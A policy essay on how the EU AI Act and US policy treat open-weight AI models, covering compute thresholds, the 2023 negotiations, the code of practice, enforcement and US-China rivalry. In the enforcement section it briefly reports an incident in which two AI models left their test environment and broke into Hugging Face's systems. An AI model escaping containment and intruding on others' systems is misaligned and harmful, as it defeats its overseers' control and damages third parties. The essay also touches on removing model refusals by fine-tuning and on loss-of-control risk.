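DeepSeek-R1 is based on a model with 671 billion weights, but that model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the calculation uses the smaller number. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

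6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Llama is above the compute threshold, and DeepSeek's base model is well below it. The further training that produced R1 would have had to use twice as much compute as the base model's training to reach the threshold. Yet R1 was clearly better than Llama at mathematics and programming. The Commission could still designate such a model as having systemic risk, but it would have to justify the designation itself.

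The Commission must also update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, the Commission has a reason to lower the threshold. If the most advanced models use much more compute, the Commission might raise it instead, and some open models would regain the exemption without becoming any safer.

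A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the argument must rest on the model's "specific characteristics". This makes it difficult to rely on marginal risk, because whether a rival has already published an equally capable model is not a characteristic of the new model.

### The bargaining of autumn 2023

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the AI Act in December 2022. The European Parliament followed in June 2023 with a proposal for binding duties on "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. These duties also applied to open-source models.

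Four rounds of talks between June and October left the subject unresolved. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in a joint paper. They argued that the risks came from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. They wanted developers instead to follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's abilities and limits. They proposed no penalties at first.

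Spain, which was chairing the Council, sought a compromise in a note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Spain described its new proposal as containing "only very limited obligations" alongside codes of practice. It asked the other governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk and for open-source systems that were not high-risk. The note doesn't give a reason for the exemption or mention any danger it might increase or reduce.

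The draft attached to the note differed from the final law in ways that mattered to open-source developers:

- **Evaluation.** All providers of general-purpose models would have had to evaluate them by standard methods. The final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk.
- **Documentation.** Providers could have left information out of the documents for other firms if it was already widely available.
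- **Compute.** The threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities was 10^26 operations, ten times the final figure.
- **Users.** A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would also have counted as a systemic risk.

The exemption became less valuable as negotiators removed duties for ordinary models. Under the November duties, it could have excused open-source providers from evaluation as well as paperwork. The proposal about widely available information offered another way to avoid duplicate paperwork, since a provider could have skipped what it had already published and still documented the rest.

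The user threshold would have been hard to apply to open-weight models, because people can download and share them without registering with the developer. The final Act dropped the automatic user threshold but lets the Commission consider the number of users when it designates a model.

The final talks ran from 6 to 8 December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) cites a report by the news site Euractiv that negotiators had provisionally agreed to exempt open-source models from most of the rules. The exemption would not cover the rules on copyright, the data summary, systemic risk or responsibilities between companies in the supply chain.

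The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note dated 26 January, describes the compute threshold as higher than the Parliament had initially wanted and lower than the Council's 10^26. Its summary of the deal covers general-purpose models in some detail but doesn't mention open source. The exemption may have been too uncontroversial to need explaining, or the governments may have cared more about the threshold. Either way, the official record of the bargaining doesn't show that anyone chose the exemption because open models are safer.

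### Safety arguments and European industry

The best-known lobbying came from two young European companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should return to its original purpose of regulating product safety. He said application developers would then demand models that met their needs, and lawmakers wouldn't have to regulate models directly. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha also wanted the rules to cover uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and publicly opposed strict rules for models.

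Part of this was an argument about safety. Databricks and Governor Newsom later made much the same case for regulating uses. Like the earlier argument, theirs does not address the danger from an attacker or a model that escapes control.

The other part was about whether Europe would have AI companies of its own. Supporters of Mistral and Aleph Alpha feared that new rules would burden them more than much larger American competitors. After the December deal, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent or produce. This concern can justify keeping compliance costs low, but it isn't evidence that a particular model is safe to publish.

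The industrial argument also had little to do with open weights. Aleph Alpha's main models were closed, so an open-source exemption would not have helped them, but removing models from the law would have helped a great deal. Mistral published some of its models but also needed to earn money, and in February 2024, weeks before the Parliament's final vote, it launched a closed flagship model, Mistral Large, and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

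Some members of the Parliament felt misled, because Mistral had presented itself as a European alternative to the American giants while it was negotiating with one of them. Mistral replied that it would also keep publishing open models. The deal suggests that critics were right to separate Mistral's commercial interests from those of open source in general, though it doesn't refute Mensch's argument about products.

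The companies and their allies got part of what they wanted. The Act relies on a code of practice, which is softer than detailed legal rules, and developers of most smaller models have few duties. But the Act's duties are binding, and the Commission can fine developers that break them.

### What counts as open source

An exemption for "open-source" AI gives companies a reason to stretch the term. Under recital 103, the exemption doesn't cover AI components that a provider sells or otherwise monetises, for example through technical support, a software platform or the use of personal data. Uploading a model to an open repository doesn't by itself count as monetisation.

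A strict reading of this could have excluded almost every company that publishes weights and also sells services. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) took a more lenient view of paid services offered alongside a model that people can use freely without them. A provider that charges for commercial use and offers free access only to academics doesn't qualify for the exemption.

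The guidelines also exclude licences that allow only research, or that restrict use once a company has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama models probably don't qualify even when they are small. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which is more open than Meta's by this definition because it allows almost any use.

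This strictness is meant to protect freedom of use and has little to do with safety. A limit on companies with 700 million users doesn't stop researchers from examining the weights, and removing the limit doesn't make a model less dangerous.

The guidelines also address modified copies, a major point of dispute in California. As a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and removing the model's refusals through ordinary fine-tuning would use far less. Even above that level, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

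SB 1047 set a similar dividing line for the largest models, but it would have required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes involving copies below the line. The AI Act has no equivalent liability rule, though it requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to consider before release what might happen if people removed the model's guardrails.

### The code of practice

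Independent experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or by other means. The code's transparency chapter repeats the open-source exemption, while its safety chapter applies to every model with systemic risk, including open ones.

The safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control therefore has the same formal status as the two dangers that dominated NTIA's inquiry, and a developer can't complete its assessment by testing only what attackers might do.

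The code also includes a kind of marginal-risk test. Signatories don't have to meet its security standard for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense if the threat is theft, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. The requirement also ends when a company publishes the weights, since there is nothing left to steal.

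A model is harder to monitor after publication. The code suggests methods that work without access to users' requests, such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. These methods might reveal that criminals were sharing a modified model, but they would probably miss a person who used it alone and told nobody.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code, even though they had campaigned against direct regulation of models. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

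### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Providers of models that were already on the market when the rules took effect, including many open-weight models, have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents, evaluate models and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The higher figure applies, so a start-up that gives its model away and has almost no turnover could in theory be fined €15 million.

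Article 93 of the Act also allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The publisher of an open-weight model can't fully comply once people have downloaded copies, so the AI Office's best opportunity to prevent harm from such a model is between the notification and the release.

Using that opportunity requires staff who can evaluate a model quickly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published a few days before the powers began, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

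An incident in July 2026 had shown why early information matters for closed models too. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. The incident was much closer to loss of control than to misuse, and keeping the weights private had not prevented it.

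### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left the open-source exemption in Article 53 unchanged, but added a ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December and covers open-source systems.

It also applies to systems that weren't designed for this purpose, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use them to make such images and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The legislators suggested cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. These precautions should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". A provider would therefore have a better defence if someone had bypassed its safeguards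 by retraining the model than if they had simply reworded a prompt.

When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for its system. The legislators wrote that what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, and gave open-source releases as an example. The law therefore requires less of the publisher of a downloadable image generator after release, even though copies of the generator may be easier to misuse.

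## Concentrated power and national rivalry

Mistral and its allies warned that strict rules could leave Europe without AI companies of its own. Many people who wrote to NTIA also worried about who would control AI, but they often did not distinguish between three fears: that a few companies would dominate the market, that a few companies or governments would gain political power through AI, and that a rival country would take the lead.

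Any of these can happen without the others. A company could have a monopoly on AI and little political power, like a closely regulated water company. Ten companies could compete fiercely and all hand their users' conversations to the same government. Either could happen in a country well ahead of its rivals.

| Fear | How publishing weights could help | How it could fail or backfire |
|---|---|---|
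| A few companies dominate the market | Other firms can build products without depending on a leading developer | The same few companies may still own the chips and data centres |
| A few companies or governments gain political power | People have a model that nobody can withdraw or alter | Someone who wants power over others can download it too |
| A rival state takes the lead | More of the world builds on the home country's models | The rival's companies and armed forces get the model as well |

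The strength of the published model also matters more for some of these fears than for others. A start-up that sells contract-drafting software needs only a model that drafts contracts well, but a newspaper investigating a government with a much stronger private model may get little protection from a weaker published one.

### Who named the concern

In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) explicitly raised the concern about concentrated power on the first page of their argument. They wrote that the rise of closed models largely reflected "existing concentrations of power in the hands of a few leading companies", and they feared that large technology companies would extend their dominance into AI. They also borrowed a political argument from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, that part of the internet should remain a commons, owned by neither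 companies nor the government.

The consumer-rights group Public Knowledge was just as open about it. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, argued that newcomers to AI face very high barriers because only a few companies have enough computing power to train the best models, and large firms already hold huge amounts of user data. Published weights let a newcomer skip the most expensive stage of training. Garcia and colleagues also saw a political benefit, since journalists and researchers who can examine a model provide a check on its developer's power.

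Their historical example was the Bell System, America's telephone monopoly, which settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to license 7,820 patents for free. Many small, young companies used the patents to develop new products. But the settlement also barred Bell from entering any industry other than telecommunications, and Garcia and colleagues cite research finding that free patents did little where a dominant company had other ways to keep rivals out. A company that publishes a model accepts no such limits, so it can compete with the start-ups that use the model and keep its next one private.

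According to the Open Source Initiative, Access Now worried about the power of "Big Tech" and wanted developers to consider how their models affect marginalised communities. This sounds at least partly like a concern about political power. It wouldn't necessarily lead someone to favour open weights, because Meta, then their best-known American publisher, is itself a Big Tech company.

The investors had more obvious financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued that open models don't reserve AI for "gatekeeper companies with the most market power or resources", in a passage NTIA quoted in the *Competition, Innovation, and Research* chapter of its final report. The firm also warned that if many businesses rely on a few closed models, a single compromised model could do widespread damage.

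Its co-founder Ben Horowitz was blunter in an interview with Axios (2024) that February, calling parts of President Biden's executive order, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies had bent the rules in their own favour. The order's only action on open weights was to ask for a study. a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) describes the firm as a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers, so the firm would gain directly from the policy it recommended.

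Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, told NTIA that it had seen a growing number of them build on open models. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, Y Combinator emphasised opportunities for new companies more than the danger of monopoly.

When NTIA decided against restrictions in July 2024, Axios (2024) called the decision good news for companies trying to compete with the dominant ones, and listed start-ups, Meta and IBM among the winners. But nonprofits with no obvious commercial stake had made much the same argument about competition, so investors' interests aren't a good reason to dismiss it. The nonprofits wanted more than freedom to publish. Public Knowledge, for example, also wanted public computing resources and stricter duties for developers that keep their models closed. One way to test an investor's sincerity would be to ask whether it would still object to a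 gatekeeper it partly owned.

### What open weights can change

An advanced model costs a lot to train but little to copy. NTIA pointed out that such markets tend to end up with a few large companies, because the successful ones can spend more on the next product. It concluded that open weights might make the market for AI applications more competitive, but were "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry".

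The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, shows how both can be true. It is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Suppose three companies with equal market shares train the best models, and four companies with equal market shares sell contract-drafting software. Then someone publishes a good model, and the number of companies selling the software grows to twenty.

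| Market | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|
| Training the best models | 3 × 33.3² ≈ 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Contract-drafting software | 4 × 25² = 2,500 | 20 × 5² = 500 |

The software market becomes far less concentrated, but none of the twenty companies can afford to train the next leading model. In 2024 Meta expected to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year. NTIA estimated that these would cost over $7 billion. Leading universities had a few hundred. A proposed national research resource, meant to give academics and others access to computing power, would have cost $2.6 billion over six years.

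All twenty companies might also rent computers from the same few firms. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the White House in a later consultation that Google, Amazon and Microsoft held two-thirds of the world cloud market, and Nvidia 90% of the market for the graphics chips AI uses. Trivedi and Meysenburg conceded that it would be hard for open models to reduce concentration in computing and specialised hardware. The American Civil Liberties Union and others told NTIA that the big cloud companies did not have to host open models and might favour their own. NTIA warned that open weights could therefore make the industry look more competitive than it is.

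A downloaded model gives even a start-up that rents all its computing some independence. If the start-up builds its product on a closed model, the model's developer could raise the price, or cut off access if the start-up was becoming a competitor. With a downloaded model, the start-up can usually move to another cloud company and keep its product running.

NTIA also mentioned that if customers switch to free models, closed developers will earn less and may invest less in expensive research. Someone worried about monopoly might consider that a fair trade for more competition, but someone who wants America to stay ahead of China probably would not.

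### How openness can entrench a large company

NTIA also took seriously the objection that a large company can use openness to strengthen its own position. The company publishes a free model before its competitors do. Outside developers build on the model, find faults and write improvements, which the company can use without paying. Once the model becomes the standard, smaller rivals struggle to attract users, and the company can start charging for it. NTIA cited a report that Meta would charge the largest cloud companies to offer Llama 2.

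Meta published PyTorch, software for building AI models, in 2016. It told NTIA that more than 2,400 people had contributed to PyTorch and that users had built over 150,000 projects with it. The researcher Alex Engler, whom NTIA quoted, saw PyTorch's success as a way for Meta to benefit from public research and from a supply of engineers already trained on its tools. Engler wrote this in 2021, and a year later Meta handed PyTorch over to a separate foundation, which somewhat weakens Engler's example.

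Cloud companies can benefit too. When a reporter asked why Microsoft would support Llama 2, which might reduce the value of its partner OpenAI, a spokesperson answered that offering a choice of models would help keep Microsoft the "go-to cloud platform for AI work".

Still, a start-up is usually better off with Meta's free model than without it. The objection is a better argument for supplementing open weights than for banning them. NTIA thought the benefits would be larger if people also had access to training data and computing power. It also quoted a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union and others that companies might give up openness once it had served its purpose, knowing that smaller developers couldn't continue alone.

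### Two ways to lead a rival

NTIA and Meta both wanted the United States to stay ahead of rival states, but they drew nearly opposite lessons about open weights.

The *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter of NTIA's report warned that published weights could undercut American export controls on advanced chips. Those controls are meant to slow the development of military AI in certain countries by limiting their computing power. A Chinese company that downloaded a trained model could skip the training and use its chips to run the model. Training Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, took as much computing as processing about 47 trillion tokens with the finished model. The company would still need chips to run the model, so published weights get around only part of the controls.

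Meta argued that restricting American open models would leave "a vacuum that other countries would be eager to fill". It wanted developers around the world to build on American technology, which would also spread American values. When NTIA asked commenters which risks of open weights were the most severe, Meta responded with a risk of restricting them. It said the worst outcome would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries kept investing in them.

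NTIA and Meta disagree partly because they measure the lead differently. NTIA warns about what a rival state can do with AI, while Meta warns about whose models the world uses. Their arguments are also strongest in different circumstances. Suppose, on an invented scale, that America's best private model scores 100 and an American company publishes one that scores 85. A rival state can then use the published model or its own best model, whichever is better.

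| Rival's own best model | America's lead before release | America's lead after release |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 15 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |

If the rival is at 70, publication halves America's lead, and a ban would leave foreign businesses with only a mediocre alternative to download. NTIA's warning is strongest in this case. If the rival is at 90 and publishes its model, American weights add nothing to what the rival can do. But without a good American alternative, more of the world will build on the rival's technology, which is what Meta feared.

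The dispute depended partly on how good foreign models were in 2024. NTIA wrote that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. Meta pointed to Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba in China and to a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, all of which claimed to match or beat leading American models on at least some tests. These were mostly the developers' own claims, but if they were accurate, the American lead was much smaller than NTIA suggested.

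NTIA acknowledged Meta's side, writing that American open models could displace those of rival states, help the United States set international norms and strengthen relations with allies. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* listed denying advanced models to rival states as an advantage of restrictions, and the risk of driving talent and investment abroad as a disadvantage. The agency admitted that it did not know how much open weights added to rivals' military research.

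Trivedi and Meysenburg thought the danger was exaggerated. They argued that China's government would not want to rely on American open models, because it would fear hidden security flaws and want more control, and that it could train its own anyway. They also predicted that an American policy favouring openness would further isolate China, whose government they considered largely hostile to openness.

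### The rise of Chinese open-weight models

Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, observers began to speculate that Beijing would force Chinese companies to close their models, but the companies kept releasing open-weight models. Trivedi and Meysenburg were right that China could train its own models, but wrong about its attitude to openness. Meta cited better evidence of that attitude in a footnote, which pointed out that releasing AI under open-source terms was already a stated goal of Chinese policy.

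By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about half as far behind the closed frontier as the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. This resembles the second row of the table. Publishing another model as strong as Ergo would probably add little to what Chinese developers can already do, but publishing the best closed American model would still help them. NTIA's warning therefore now applies mainly to models that American companies keep private.

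It is hard to say how much American open weights helped China catch up. CNAS told NTIA that leading Chinese developers had copied Llama's design and training process to build models of similar quality. They still had to train those models themselves. DeepSeek later trained the model underlying R1 with less than a tenth of the computing used for Llama 3.1 405B, which suggests that efficient training also substantially reduced the effect of the chip controls.

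American officials now worry more about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. In a joint House report on Chinese AI models published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's claim that people had tried to distil its Claude models on an industrial scale through its API. Claude is closed, so a ban on publishing American weights would not have prevented these attempts.

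Meta's prediction was more accurate. The House committee found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes with Chinese models on price and performance. Meta had expected restrictions to cause this gap, but Washington had never restricted American companies' freedom to publish.

Meta's comment to NTIA suggests a likelier cause. Meta said that publishing a model might not make business sense, given that training could soon cost more than $1 billion. Companies that are free to give away their best models may still prefer to sell them. The freedom to publish was therefore not enough to keep American open models in the lead. A ban might still have left an even bigger gap, since American companies did publish some strong models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

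### Good for competition, bad for American leadership

The rise of Chinese open models has been fairly good news for people who fear monopoly. Webster describes OpenAI and Anthropic as facing cheaper competitors whose models customers can adapt and run themselves. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent. NTIA was right that open weights would help companies that build applications, but it may have underestimated their effect on the companies that train the largest models, which now have to compete with free ones. But those free models come from developers with substantial resources, so NTIA was probably right that downloading weights would not turn many small companies into frontier developers.

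The same development is a setback for those who fear a rival state. The House Homeland Security Committee considers China's open releases a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that China has begun to make money from it. This is NTIA's objection about entrenchment, applied to a country instead of a company. NTIA and Meta had hoped American open models would do something close to this for the United States.

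The conflict is awkward for people who have used both arguments. In its recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, a16z wrote that helping start-ups ("Little Tech") compete would advance both the economy and national security. But if the cheapest good model is Chinese, start-ups have a reason to use it and the government has a reason to discourage them.

People worried about political power can reasonably disagree about foreign open-weight models. Meta warned that foreign models might be subject to the laws or political oversight of unfriendly governments, and the House committee warned that ordinary tests may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. But a Chinese developer can't alter or switch off a model that a business has already downloaded.

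The committee's chairmen compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, even after a congressional committee warned in 2012 that it was a threat, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. Meta had also used Huawei as a warning, but against unclear American rules, which it argued had discouraged companies from helping to set 5G standards alongside Huawei and so had helped Huawei to dominate the market. The source Meta quoted supports only the claim about standards.

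The comparison with network equipment is imperfect. A downloaded model doesn't depend on its maker for updates, and a business can often replace it more easily than a carrier can replace equipment on thousands of towers. Businesses are more likely to become dependent if they build their products around one family of models and come to rely on the next version.

### American policy since 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and treated American leadership in them as a strategic asset. This was much closer to Meta's position than to NTIA's warning. According to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List in 2025, which would effectively have blocked American access to their technology without a licence.

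The US government was encouraging American companies to publish models while considering whether to stop them from using Chinese ones. These policies are consistent if the aim is national leadership, but much less so if the aim is competition or free access to AI.

After the release of Kimi K3, officials discussed curbs including purchasing rules and cybersecurity warnings, which would discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Zhou reported that by mid-October they had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argued that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because a model is useless without hardware to run it.

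In November the administration was considering a rule that would require American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes this as a way to shame companies into switching without angering industry or Beijing. It was not clear whether the idea had much support. A disclosure rule could reveal how widely businesses use Chinese models, which the House committee said was hard to track, but it would do little to stop someone who downloads a model to cause harm.

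The House committee's first group of recommendations was titled "Build the American Alternative". In 2024, NTIA had mentioned subsidies and government purchasing as ways to promote open models, but thought that promoting them might make many of the risks worse. A subsidy for American open models might win customers back from Chinese developers, but it would not reduce the capabilities an attacker can download, and might increase them if the American models were stronger.

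Beijing's own policy could also change. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. If it stopped open releases, companies such as Airbnb could keep running the models they had already downloaded, but would need another supplier for the next generation.
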